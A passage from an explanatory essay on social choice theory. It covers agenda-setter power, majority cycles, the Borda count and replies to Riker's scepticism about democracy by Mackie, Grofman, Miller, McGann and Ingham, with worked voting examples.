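The setter's task is easier if she can move money between voters. When she takes some from one voter and shares it among herself and all the others, everyone except that voter gains. Under simple majority rule, she then needs at most three rounds to get her favourite policy. This gives her a reason to attach local projects or payments to an unrelated bill.

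When policy has one dimension, the setter cannot get a result she prefers to any existing policy between her own ideal and the median voter's. When it has two dimensions and her ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals, there are still at least some existing policies she cannot improve on. She may therefore gain by adding a third issue, even one on which the existing policy already suits her.

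She also needs a deadline. Suppose the talks end only when the voters reject a proposal or the setter proposes to keep the policy in force. If y is in force and she proposes x, the voters know that she will propose w next. A majority prefers y to w, so it rejects x. Starting from z, the setter can now get only y, her third choice. A fixed schedule helps her because she can offer x in the last round, when she has no chance to propose w afterwards. Ali and colleagues suggest that a setter may therefore want to create a deadline, perhaps by tying a bill to the date for raising a debt ceiling.

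A setter can also do worse when she is free to adapt her proposals. Suppose x beats each of the other three policies, while w beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. A setter who can fix the agenda in advance announces w and then y, leaving out x. Voters accept w because rejecting it would lead to y. But if she cannot bind herself, everyone knows she would propose x in the last round if z were still in force, since x is the best policy she could then pass. Voters therefore reject w and get x, the Condorcet winner. Ali and colleagues also discuss cases like this one, in which the setter's power comes from her ability to keep the most popular policy off the agenda.

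### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter can keep the most popular option from voters even when there is no cycle, with a single issue and a single vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body that proposes a budget which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that is set by law and that the body cannot change. The body wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

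Suppose the median voter wants to spend 5 million, the fallback is 2 million, and voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. A budget of 8 million is as far above the median voter's ideal as the fallback is below it, so the median voter is indifferent between them. Everybody who wants more than 5 million prefers 8 million to 2 million, so the proposal passes if the median voter accepts when indifferent. Anything above 8 million fails. The agenda setter never puts the Condorcet winner, 5 million, to a vote.

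| Fallback (millions) | Largest budget that passes (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 |

If the fallback budget is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it by a million raises the largest budget the setter can get passed by a million. If the fallback is at or above that ideal, no larger budget passes, so the setter does best by keeping it.

A very low fallback can produce a budget larger than any voter wants. If three voters' ideal budgets are 3, 5 and 7 million and the fallback is zero, a budget of 10 million passes by two votes to one. All three would prefer 7 million to 10 million, but they can choose only between 10 million and nothing.

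Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a proposal in the US Congress for "zero-base" budgeting, under which programmes would have had to justify their whole budgets every few years. Its supporters hoped to eliminate waste, but if members of Congress considered a programme essential, the threat of losing it could make them accept a larger budget than before. A law that guaranteed a moderate level of spending might restrain the agency better.

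The exact figures depend on voters disliking overspending and underspending equally. When some voters mind one more than the other, someone other than the median voter can cast the decisive vote. The model also leaves out uncertainty, low turnout and bargaining between groups. Rosenthal (1990), one of its inventors, acknowledged in *The Setter Model* that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But the model predicts that a worse fallback leads to a larger approved budget, and researchers can check this with real voters.

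The setter's advantage comes from a monopoly on proposals. If anyone could amend the budget of 8 million, somebody who wanted less could propose 5 million, which would beat either 8 million or 2 million. With a single issue, open amendment tends to bring the result back to the median.

When a group is dividing money, allowing open amendment may only shift power to whoever proposes last. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, study a group whose members take turns making proposals, each of which replaces the earlier ones if it passes. They find that in some common kinds of distributive politics, the last proposer is effectively a dictator once enough members have had a turn. A chair who lets everyone make a proposal but decides who goes last may therefore give up very little power.

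### Rules that create stability, and who chooses them

A country with cyclical preferences can keep the same policy for years partly because real legislatures do not let members vote on every policy against every other. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, showed that voting on one dimension at a time can produce a stable result where unrestricted majority rule would not.

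In the council of three, members 1, 2 and 3 want 40, 60 and 40 million for schools, so a separate vote on schools produces 40. They want 40, 40 and 60 million for roads, so the vote on roads also produces 40. Once the budget is 40 and 40, nobody can win a majority for changing either figure alone. Members 2 and 3 would both prefer 50 and 50, but the rules bar them from proposing both changes together.

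This budget is exactly what member 1 wants. Whoever introduced the rule about separate votes gave member 1 a victory without proposing any budget, so the rule is a form of agenda control. Members 2 and 3 are a majority and have a reason to abolish the rule.

In his reply, Riker agreed that institutions shape outcomes and urged political scientists to study them, but he pointed out that people choose their institutions too. If a rule reliably produces a certain policy, those who dislike the policy will come to dislike the rule, and the disagreement over policy becomes a disagreement over rules. He called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". Shepsle returned to the problem much later in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, where he asked whether rules that people can reinterpret and revise are too unstable a foundation for the study of institutions.

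A rule therefore provides more stability the harder it is to change. If the council can change its procedure by simple majority, members 2 and 3 can vote to allow packages and pass 50 and 50 the same day. They might still hesitate, because once packages are allowed, member 1 can offer one of them a better deal at the other's expense. If changing the procedure requires unanimity, member 1 can block the change and keep the budget at 40 and 40 indefinitely.

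## The reply that a majority will usually exists

Rules that hold a decision in place matter less if majority preferences rarely cycle. Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles, agenda control and strategic voting are not harmful, frequent or incurable enough to count against democracy. Before starting graduate school in midlife, he had helped to found a forestry workers' cooperative movement, lobbied for its members and organised election campaigns. He recalls in *A long, dark shadow over democratic politics* that nothing he had seen in those years resembled the models his teachers presented.

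The political scientist Bernard Grofman, who works in the same mathematical tradition as Riker, had reached a similar view a decade earlier. In *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics* (1993), he points out that Arrow's theorem shows what can go wrong, not what will. He compares the search for real cycles to hunting for the Loch Ness monster. Election records and surveys provide evidence of how often cycles occur, but both men also have theoretical reasons to expect few.

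### Options on a line

Duncan Black's result about the median voter, which the school budget illustrated, requires only single-peaked preferences, not amounts or distances. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) defines a group's preferences as single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that every voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Voters may rank an option on one side of their favourite above or below an option on the other.

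Suppose three councillors rank four possible speed limits:

- Voter 1: 20, 30, 40, 50
- Voter 2: 30, 40, 20, 50
- Voter 3: 50, 40, 30, 20

Their favourites are 20, 30 and 50, so the median is 30. Voters 2 and 3 prefer 30 to 20, and voters 1 and 2 prefer it to 40 and to 50. The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters. The median voter prefers the median option to any rival, and so does everyone whose favourite lies on the other side of the median from that rival. Together they are a majority. Contests among the other options cannot form a cycle either, and here majorities rank the limits 30, 40, 20, 50.

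Members also gain nothing by voting strategically. If the council adopts the median of the limits its members name, voter 3 cannot raise the limit by asking for 70 instead of 50. Voter 1 can change the limit only by naming a figure above 30, which moves it further from voter 1's preferred 20. Hervé Moulin proved the general result in 1980.

Ingham's country at war shows how the pattern can fail. Its options seem to form a line, from ending the war through carrying on to escalating. The doves and the centrists fit this line, but the all-or-nothing group ranks the middle option last. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle of three options last. In this cycle each option is some group's last choice, so no reordering of the options would make every group's preferences single-peaked.

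### Electorates that only partly agree

Majority rule can produce a coherent ranking even when many voters rank the options in unusual ways. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 voters rank the options along a left-right line, while the other 700 rank them at random. In each head-to-head contest the 700 split almost evenly, typically with a margin of about 26 votes, so the 300 decide the result unless they are close to a tie themselves. Grofman and Scott Feld found that American voters in 1980 held every possible ranking of the presidential candidates, yet the majority ranking fitted the candidates' positions from left to right.

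However, the exceptions have to be disorganised. If 40 per cent of voters in Ingham's country are doves, 35 per cent are centrists and 25 per cent are in the all-or-nothing group, majorities still cycle even though three quarters of voters fit the line.

Similarity among voters also makes cycles less likely. The calculations that alarmed Riker treat every ranking as equally likely, which makes each contest in a large electorate a near-tie that chance can decide. But if each of 10,000 voters has a 52 per cent chance of preferring A to B, A's expected lead is 400 votes, while chance typically moves the margin by only about 100. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, concludes that even the slightest departure from equal likelihood makes cycles rarer as the number of voters grows.

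This is too strong, because some departures have the opposite effect. Suppose that 20 per cent of people hold each of the three rankings in Condorcet's cycle, and the other three possible rankings share the remaining 40 per cent equally. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with about 53 per cent of the vote, and a larger electorate makes the cycle more certain. Mackie's better argument is that people live in the same world and have the same basic nature, so their rankings tend to resemble one another. This is plausible, but it needs evidence.

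Indifference can also prevent cycles. Many voters know which few candidates they like and lump the rest together. If everyone does this and abstains between candidates they regard as equal, A beats B exactly when more people like A than like B. Majority rule then ranks the candidates by how many people like them, so there can be no cycle. Grofman thinks this explains much of the consistency he and Feld found in elections where voters ranked the candidates.

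Political parties may also reduce many issues to a single dimension. A member of Congress who claims to be liberal has reason to vote as other liberals do, since activists and donors will notice any lapse. In Grofman's example, a newly elected liberal from a state without strip mining will still find it wise to oppose strip mining, and the issue then becomes part of what "liberal" means. Legislators' positions can therefore lie close to a single dimension even if voters' positions don't.

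### Can discussion produce a shared line?

The political theorist David Miller, and later John Dryzek and Christian List, argued that discussion protects a group against cycles. People who talk an issue through may still want different things, but they can reach what List calls meta-agreement, a shared view of what the choice is about.

In energy policy, for example, participants notice that some sources are cheap but dirty while others are clean but expensive. They learn that coal is at one end, wind at the other and natural gas in between. Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the other sources by how close they are to it.

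List and colleagues tested this idea with nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. The polls covered 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, List and colleagues found the ordering of the options that fitted the most participants and measured the share it fitted.

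| Public attention to the issue beforehand | Number of issues | Average share fitting one ordering before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | up 14 points |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | up 12 points |
| High | 3 | 75% | down 1 point |

The figure of 75 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because each of those three issues had only three options, and some ordering of three options always fits at least two thirds of the people who rank them without ties. But the gains on the other issues were real. The largest was on a proposal for towns around New Haven to share tax revenue, where the proportion of participants who fitted a common ordering rose from 52 to 80 per cent. Participants still wanted different things, and on average they agreed slightly less about their favourite option after the weekend than before it. Those who ended up knowing more about the subject moved further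 towards a common ordering.

Riker anticipated the pattern. He accepted that debate and civic education could give voters a common view of an issue, but expected this to happen only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important long before it attracts attention.

A more awkward fact for the theory is that all 13 issues in their results had a Condorcet winner before the weekend as well as after it, so discussion wasn't needed to produce one. But the winner changed on eight of the issues. Among Australians considering a republic, for example, it changed from a president elected by the people to one appointed by parliament.

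This fits Mackie's own doubts about discussion. He values it because people owe one another reasons, but thinks there are few cycles for it to resolve. He also thinks it can divide people who had agreed. A pacifist, a hard-headed strategist and a nationalist who wants to fight a different enemy may all favour ending a war until they hear one another's reasons.

Discussion might even create cycles in some conditions. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated people who revise their rankings after hearing those of others. When the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, rational deliberation tended to produce incoherent group preferences.

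### Living with a cycle

Some cycles do no harm because they involve only options that a Condorcet winner beats. Others disappear once voters stop supporting changes that bring them only tiny gains. In the five-member council described earlier, a slightly different budget could beat 50 and 50 after one member changed their mind. If each member votes for a new budget only when it is at least 0.2 million closer to their ideal, no proposal can beat 50 and 50. Grofman calls this giving the existing policy the benefit of the doubt, and thinks voters often do so because they are unsure what a change would bring. The drawback is a bias towards whatever policy is already in force.

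He also describes a cycle that an academic department might really face. The members must vote yes or no on a controversial matter, or leave it to the dean. Suppose their preferences are as follows:

- 40 per cent: yes, dean, no
- 35 per cent: dean, no, yes
- 25 per cent: no, yes, dean

Grofman suggests several ways for the department to decide. It could drop the option with the fewest first places, or the one with the most last places, and vote between the remaining two. It could also use the Borda count. He expects people to accept any such method if they adopt it in advance.

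With these numbers, both kinds of elimination remove "no", and "yes" then beats "dean" by 65 to 35. Under the Borda count, "dean" wins with 110 points, against 105 for "yes" and 85 for "no". Any of these methods gives the department a decision despite the cycle, but whoever chooses the method can still choose the result if they can predict the members' preferences.

Mackie adds that a cycle need not mean that all its options are equally good. In one of his examples, 99 voters have these rankings:

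- 1 voter: X, Y, Z
- 49 voters: Z, X, Y
- 49 voters: Y, Z, X

X beats Y by 50 votes to 49, Y beats Z by the same margin, and Z beats X by 98 to 1. Treating the three as tied would ignore nearly everyone's preference for Z over X. The Borda count gives Z 147 points, Y 99 and X 51. This ranking seems to reflect what these voters want much better, although Y would still beat Z by one vote.

### The attack on Arrow's conditions

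Mackie wants to use the Borda count as an ideal standard, so he has to answer Arrow's theorem. He attacks the two conditions that exclude the familiar voting methods. The requirement that a procedure work for all possible rankings excludes pairwise majority voting, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives excludes the Borda count and plurality voting.

Mackie objects to the requirement that a voting rule work for every possible set of preferences, arguing that "we need a voting rule for the worlds humans are likely to inhabit". On this view, we shouldn't reject a rule because it would fail under preferences that people are unlikely to have. This is a fair answer to the claim that Arrow proved democracy impossible, but it makes the defence of majority voting depend on which preferences people actually have, and these could differ between a national electorate and a committee of seven.

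More fundamentally, he thinks nobody has adequately justified the independence condition, and he cites an experiment by Todd Davies and colleagues. They showed people sets of individual rankings and asked which option the group should choose, without mentioning any voting method. Almost everybody gave answers that violated independence.

Mackie's own example is a reception for nine people that can offer only one drink. Five guests from the business school prefer beer to coffee, and four lawyers prefer coffee to beer but rank beer second. Then four theologians replace the lawyers. They also prefer coffee, but they are teetotal and rank beer last of the six drinks. Beer still beats coffee by five votes to four, and a procedure that respects independence must rank the two drinks the same way in both cases. The Borda count, however, chooses beer by 41 points to 40 with the lawyers and coffee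 by 40 to 25 with the theologians.

Dowding accepts that the theologians have a grievance, but doubts that the Borda count measures it. He adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just after beer, and the theologians also rank them below it. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, though the theologians still will not drink it. The result depends on how many drinks voters rank between coffee and beer, so the Borda count only appeared to measure how strongly the theologians objected. Dowding thinks that if their objection deserves special weight, they need a right that protects it, which no method of counting rankings will provide.

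An organiser who wants alcohol served therefore only has to add drinks to the menu. The theologians can make coffee win again, by 56 points to 45, if they dishonestly rank beer below the spirits, but they have to anticipate the trick. The organiser doesn't need a cycle, as with candidate D among the 21 voters. Giving up independence removes the cycles that Riker feared, but the organiser can still change the result by choosing the options.

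### Do reasonable methods agree?

Riker's examples of methods that pick different winners seem contrived to Mackie. He argues that on real preferences, the common methods tend to choose the same winner and produce similar rankings. He attributes this to two shared aims, equality (giving each voter the same weight) and centrality (choosing an option as close as practicable to what the most people want). If opinion clusters around a centre, different methods of finding it should give similar results.

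This answer weakens the argument from Malkevitch's 55 ballots without refuting it. Methods can agree in most elections and still disagree in a close one, when the choice of method matters most. It is also doubtful that plurality voting belongs among the methods that usually agree. Grofman, who generally plays down manipulation, admits that plurality is open to important kinds of it. Mackie notes that plurality tends to discourage all but two serious candidates from standing, which hides its faults. As a result, voters also never get to judge the candidates who stayed away.

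### Several issues, money and high stakes

Black's theorem covers only one dimension. For several dimensions, Mackie relies on the results about voters who look ahead, which show that outcomes stay near the middle when there are many voters and many of them hold moderate views. The will of the majority is then a small region of acceptable policies instead of a single policy, and an agenda setter can still choose within that region. Mackie concedes that the region can be larger in a legislature, which has fewer and less varied members than the electorate, and larger still when two parties are far apart.

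When voters divide money, there is no central option that a majority cannot overturn. Suppose three people share 90 pounds equally. Two of them can vote to take 45 each, and the third can then offer one of those two 60 pounds and keep 30. The same move works against any division, and it also helped the agenda setter who could shift money between voters. Adding voters or making them more alike does not help, because the problem arises from everyone wanting more of the same money. Mackie accepts that theory predicts instability here, but observes that some legislatures settle on giving every member a share, perhaps out of a concern for fairness. That depends on restraint, which majority rule does not require. The problem is also widespread, because taxes and public spending nearly always involve some division of money.

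The rarity of cycles is also less reassuring if they are more likely when the stakes are high. Party loyalties keep disagreements over routine questions on a single line, such as left to right. A question that splits the parties, as slavery did in the United States, may not fit on that line, and Riker thought losing politicians deliberately looked for such questions. An average over hundreds of ordinary votes could hide cycles in the few votes that mattered most. Mackie disputes Riker's reading of the slavery case, so Mackie's reply on this point depends on the historical evidence.

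Dowding praises the historical chapters as the best part of Mackie's *Democracy Defended*, but finds it "less convincing on why Riker might be wrong theoretically". One of his reasons concerns the evidence that cycles are rare. Arrow's theorem is about people's rankings of everything society might do, whereas ballots list only the options that survived earlier selection by parties, donors and the candidates themselves. Cutting the list to two options makes cycles impossible. A clear majority winner among the names on a ballot is therefore compatible with Riker's view that voting lets people reject candidates without revealing what they would have chosen from a longer list.

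## The reply that majority rule needs no single will

Mackie's defence of democracy depends largely on cycles being rare. Other critics of Riker accept that cycles may be common but deny that this discredits majority rule. One of them, Ingham, thinks Mackie overstates his case. The evidence against cycles comes from choices among a few options, whereas a legislature can divide a budget in endless ways. The theorems about voting on several issues at once suggest that choices of this kind almost never have a Condorcet winner.

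### Votes as evidence of a right answer

In 1985 the California Institute of Technology held a conference that was partly a celebration of Riker's work. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, recounts how the legal philosopher Jules Coleman used the occasion to defend a version of populism against him. Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn published the argument in 1986, and the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who had commented on Coleman's paper, developed it further. It has three premises:

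1. Some political questions have a right answer, which does not depend on how people vote.
2. On these questions, people vote for what they believe the right answer to be, and not for what suits them.
3. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

The result of a vote is therefore evidence about the right answer. Like the result of a medical test, it can be useful even though it is sometimes misleading.

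This evidence can be very strong. Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of choosing correctly between two options, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right about 74 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 10,001 about 98 per cent. But if each voter has a 49 per cent chance, the majority in the larger group is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Cohen therefore thought the argument needed institutions that promote public debate and keep voters informed.

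Condorcet's theorem covers only choices between two options, while Riker's problem arises when there are three or more. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, points out that majority judgments about the common good can cycle just as preferences can. A defender could treat such a cycle as a sign that some voters have made mistakes. Suppose 100 voters judge A better than B by 60 to 40, B better than C by 55 to 45, and C better than A by 51 to 49. Condorcet advised setting aside the weakest majority, here the one for C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. This ranking agrees with 164 of the 300 individual judgments (60 + 55 + 49), more than any other ranking. If voters are equally reliable on every pair, it is also the ranking most likely to be correct.

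Cycles are therefore manageable when people disagree about facts. The first premise is harder to defend. In the war example, the doves and the all-or-nothing group might agree on every fact and still care about different things. Cohen took the right answer to be the one that fits certain principles of justice, such as equal basic liberties, but citizens disagree about those too. Schwartzberg would drop the independent standard of correctness and keep only the idea that votes express judgments. Her version is easier to accept, but it weakens the reply to Riker, because voters in a cycle can be mistaken only if there is a right answer.

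### Unstable but not arbitrary

Coleman and Ferejohn also gave a reply that does not assume there is a right answer. If voters' preferences rule out most policies, the result is not arbitrary, even if those preferences do not single out one winner. When voters look ahead, many procedures lead only to policies in the uncovered set, which tends to lie near the middle of opinion. Majorities could then be unstable while policy stayed within reasonable bounds.

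How much this achieves depends on the procedure. In the earlier example with the policies w, x, y and z, a setter who could adapt her proposals moved the group from z to w, although all three voters preferred z. Under a fixed agenda, she could not get w, but she could still choose among the other three.

### Does Riker's argument defeat his own liberalism?

Coleman and Ferejohn turned Riker's scepticism against the kind of democracy he favoured, and Mackie later pressed the same objection at length. It runs as follows:

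1. If the voting method, the agenda or strategic votes may have produced a result, nobody can infer from it what the voters want.
2. This is as true of a vote that removes an official as of a vote on policy.
3. So nobody can infer from a removal that the voters disapproved of the official.
4. Officials who know this have no reason to govern well in order to keep their jobs.

Riker had said that the only function of voting was to control officials. If the objection succeeds, voting has no function at all.

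Probably the best answer open to Riker is Dowding's, that "arbitrary" does not mean "random". Riker meant that a result need not reflect the true structure of the voters' preferences. A result can be arbitrary in this sense and still depend on how officials behave. Suppose that honest officials have a 70 per cent chance of re-election and corrupt ones a 40 per cent chance. If another term is worth £100,000 to an official, honesty is worth £30,000, so smaller bribes are not worth taking. These voters dismiss 30 per cent of the honest officials and keep 40 per cent of the corrupt ones, yet still discourage corruption. Cyclical majorities need not remove this incentive, because an official still has to please some of the voters.

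Dowding admits that an official might decide to please nobody and take bribes from the start, and that voters cannot be sure a challenger would be better. He also thinks some electoral systems punish bad officials more reliably than others. His answer works better for corruption and oppression, which nearly everyone dislikes, than for policy, because voters who want different things disagree about what a good official would do.

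Ingham describes two imaginary regimes to show what is missing from Riker's liberalism. In the first, a defeated official leaves office only if a hundred dice all come up six. This satisfies Riker's definition, which requires only that voters might remove officials, but no official would worry about being removed. Riker could repair the definition by requiring that any majority be able to ensure an official's removal.

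The second regime passes that test. Anyone may stand for office, but only members of a privileged class do. They all favour the same policies, which everyone outside their class rejects, and they do not want office for its own sake. Voters can dismiss any official, but the replacement will favour the same policies. To explain why this is undemocratic, a liberal has to appeal to the gap between the policies and what the citizens want, and Riker had ruled out any such appeal.

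Ingham concludes that Riker's argument, if sound, favours direct democracy. In an assembly of all citizens, any majority can vote down any proposal, whether or not the people have a single will. But this veto is much less useful when somebody else writes the proposals. The voters who approved a budget of 8 million could have rejected it, but they accepted it because the alternative was 2 million, even though the median voter wanted 5 million.

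### Why losers might welcome a cycle

Nicholas Miller, who defined the uncovered set, went further and argued that cycles can be good for democracy. Pluralists see politics as a contest among many overlapping groups, none of which always wins. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Miller observed that the patterns of preference they thought made democracies stable were essentially the ones that social choice theorists associated with unstable decisions. His argument has three premises:

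1. People accept defeat more readily if they have a chance of winning later.
2. In a cycle, some majority prefers another policy to whichever one is in force.
3. The losers can therefore look for partners with whom to overturn it.

So unstable policies can help to keep the political system stable. By contrast, if 60 per cent of a country's people agree with one another about everything and the other 40 per cent hold exactly the opposite views, the majority will is coherent and there are no cycles, but the 40 per cent lose every time.

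Miller (1992) made part of this precise in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. He defines a permanent winner as a voter who is on the winning side in every possible head-to-head contest, and a permanent loser as one who is always on the losing side. If there is a permanent winner, the majority ranks the options as that voter does, and if there is a permanent loser, it ranks them in the reverse of that voter's order. Neither ranking can contain a cycle, so if majority preferences form a cycle, there are no permanent winners or losers.

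A group can also avoid permanent winners and losers without a cycle. One of Miller's examples has three voters:

- Voter 1: A, D, B, C
- Voter 2: B, D, A, C
- Voter 3: C, D, B, A

D is nobody's favourite, but it beats every other option by two votes to one. Majorities rank the options D, B, A, C, so there is no cycle, yet every voter wins some contests and loses others. Victories can therefore be shared out through broad compromise, not only through cycles.

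### How minorities can trade votes

Cycles can also help people who care intensely about one issue. Suppose that a region has three equally large groups and has to decide whether to ban hunting and whether to close small village schools. The groups rank the possible outcomes from best to worst:

- Townspeople: both, only the ban, only the closures, neither
- Hunters: only the closures, neither, both, only the ban
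- Villagers: only the ban, neither, both, only the closures

If the region votes on each issue separately, townspeople and villagers pass the hunting ban, and townspeople and hunters pass the school closures. But hunters care most about hunting and villagers care most about their schools, so each group would rather have neither measure than both. Together they are a majority and can agree to defeat both measures. Miller calls this a coalition of minorities, a term from the economist Anthony Downs.

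The deal creates a cycle. One majority prefers both measures to the ban alone, another prefers the ban alone to neither, and a third, made up of the hunters and villagers, prefers neither to both. A cycle gives a minority the chance to find partners, but those partners can leave just as easily. The townspeople can offer the hunters a better bargain, in which hunting stays legal and the schools close, which is the outcome the villagers like least.

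A coalition of minorities is possible only if enough people are outvoted on one issue but not on the other. Miller shows how this depends on the overlap between the two minorities. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour the majority side on each of two issues.

| Who is in the minority | On the majority side twice | On each side once | In the minority twice | Largest possible coalition of minorities |
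|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same people on both issues | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| No connection between the issues | 36% | 48% | 16% | 64% |
| Different people on each issue | 20% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

In the first case, the minority has nobody to trade with. Large majorities also prevent trading. If 75 per cent support each of two measures and opinions on them are unconnected, about 56 per cent want both and can pass both. Miller's argument therefore offers least to groups that lose on every issue because of who they are, and those may be the groups that most need protection.

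### Majority rule or a higher hurdle?

Riker trusted institutions that make change difficult, partly because he thought they protected people from an oppressive majority. The political scientist Anthony McGann takes the opposite view in *The Logic of Democracy*, treating cycling as a virtue of majority rule. The case for preferring majority rule to, say, a two-thirds rule begins with people who must choose a voting rule without knowing which policies will be in force or which groups they will belong to. They have most reason to fear a terrible policy that they cannot change. The more votes a rule requires, the more allies they would need to change it. Simple majority rule requires the fewest votes possible without allowing two opposite decisions to pass at once, so it makes them least likely to be stuck with such a policy.

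A council might have two blocs of three members and one of two. If a measure needs five votes, any two blocs can pass it, so the smallest bloc is as useful a partner as the others. If it needs six, the two larger blocs can pass it together, and the smallest can neither help another bloc win nor block anything. If it needs seven, every bloc has a veto, which benefits any bloc that prefers the existing policy.

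A minority that suffers under existing law needs the power to change it. In the twentieth century, United States senators who opposed civil rights laws delayed or defeated them with the filibuster, prolonged debate that only a supermajority could end. But a minority that already has the rights it needs may be safer if those rights are hard to repeal. The argument for majority rule assumes that people choosing a constitution cannot predict which position they will be in, but some groups can. It also assumes that a threatened group can find allies, but if everyone else wants to harm the group, no voting rule short of unanimity will protect it.

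McGann also holds that true majority rule requires proportional representation, which gives each party a share of seats close to its share of votes. Suppose three parties win 42, 33 and 25 per cent of the vote. Under proportional representation, any two can form a majority. If each district elects only the candidate with the most votes, the largest party may win most of the seats and govern alone. The other two then have nobody in government to bargain with until the next election, even if voters' preferences form a cycle.

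### Several majorities in control at once

The possibility of finding new partners suggests another way to understand popular control. In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, Ingham argues that several overlapping majorities can have control at once, even if society has no popular will. On this view, a majority controls an issue if its members would get what they wanted when they acted together to obtain it.

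The country at war has three such majorities, each a pair of its three groups. Each pair could have the power to make the government respect its preference, but the government cannot satisfy all three pairs at once. Control in this sense is an ability, like that of two people who can each use a shared car, though only one can drive it at a time.

Dividing money is a particularly hard case for any theory of control, because some majority could always do better under a different division. In *Social Choice and Popular Control*, Ingham presents a game-theoretic model in which majorities can exercise control even when officials only redistribute money. The model shows that control is compatible with majority cycles, but it cannot show how much control voters have in any real country.

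A theory based on ability has to explain what counts as being able. A large enough crowd acting together could overthrow most dictators, but nobody would say that the people control a dictatorship. The action has to be reasonably easy and safe, and people must be able to coordinate and have something suitable to vote for. In the regime with a privileged ruling class, a majority could dismiss every official and still not change any policy, so by this standard it has no control. Ingham's theory can therefore explain this case, which Riker's could not. The same reasoning applies to agendas. If the government never lets the country vote on ending the war, the majority that prefers peace to carrying on does not control that issue.

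### Legitimacy when nothing is best

Even if majorities have control, people on the losing side may ask why they should accept a policy when most citizens would have preferred something else. In a 2018 article, Ingham answers with an imaginary election. Everyone takes part, the campaigns are honest, and the voters are well informed and vote sincerely. B wins under the Borda count, but majority preferences form a cycle.

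According to populism, as Ingham defines it, a result is legitimate only if the people do not consider another feasible result better. If "the people" means a majority, no possible winner of this election is legitimate. Yet nobody has behaved badly and no institution has broken a democratic norm, so it is hard to see why the country should be unable to elect anybody legitimately. Ingham concludes that legitimacy depends on fair institutions and proper conduct, not on whether the result expresses a popular will. The argument does not require cycles to be common, or even to occur, because a principle of legitimacy should also give sensible answers in imaginary cases. Ingham agrees with Riker that populism is mistaken, but does not think democratic decisions lose their authority as a result.

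He mentions a 2014 book by the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn as one theory that bases legitimacy on the decision process. Their central idea is that when no option is best, a choice can still be legitimate if the process supplies reasons for it. In a later essay, *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, Patty and Penn (2015) identify the founding question of social choice theory as how to reconcile competing goals. A single person can have competing goals. An official comparing three hospital sites by cost, speed and safety could find that the first beats the second on two of the three measures, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. The problem would therefore remain even without voting, and the official would still owe the public an explanation.

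Reasons can exclude some choices. The setter who moved the group from z to w could point out that a majority had just preferred w to x, but she could not defend w against z, which all three voters preferred to w. Reasons can also favour one option within a cycle. In Mackie's example with 99 voters, supporters of Z have a better case than supporters of either rival because Z beat X almost unanimously.

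But Condorcet's original cycle is symmetrical, so any reason for choosing A has an equally good counterpart for B and for C. The setter can choose any of them and give a respectable explanation, so a duty to give reasons hardly limits her power in this case.

### Who chooses among acceptable results

Suppose that Condorcet's three voters face the same kind of choice every year with the same preferences, and vote sincerely on pairs of options. A permanent chair who likes A best leaves it out of the first vote each time, and A always wins. Voter 2, who ranks the options B, C, A, gets their last choice every year. By Miller's definition voter 2 is not a permanent loser, because a majority agrees that B is better than C, but voter 2 still never gets B or C. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer C to A, but this helps them only if they can put C to a vote against A after A has won.

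Miller came to doubt that his definition of permanent winners had much political significance, since voters care more about the final decision than about contests between options that will not prevail. They may also care more about whether the agenda is chosen fairly than about whether a cycle exists. If the three voters take turns as chair, each gets their favourite one year in three. Drawing the order of the votes by lot would give each a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite every year.

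It is harder to hold a chair to account for the result. In a cycle, whatever option wins, a majority prefers another, so a group that dismissed its chair for that reason would never keep one. It makes more sense to judge the chair on whether the rules for ordering the votes were public and stayed the same, and whether members had a chance to propose alternatives.

Taking turns to set the order does not help someone whose preferred option never reaches the ballot. Letting members add options would help, but the effects depend on the voting method. In pairwise voting with sincere voters, a new option can displace a Condorcet winner only if a majority prefers the new option to that winner. Under the Borda count, members could control the result by adding options, as the organiser did by adding drinks to the menu.

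## How often majorities cycle in practice

Riker believed that almost any large group has cyclical preferences, while Mackie and Grofman believe that few do. Researchers can now check these beliefs against thousands of sets of real rankings. Riker had very little evidence of this kind and relied partly on a calculation about imaginary voters.

### Voters who rank at random

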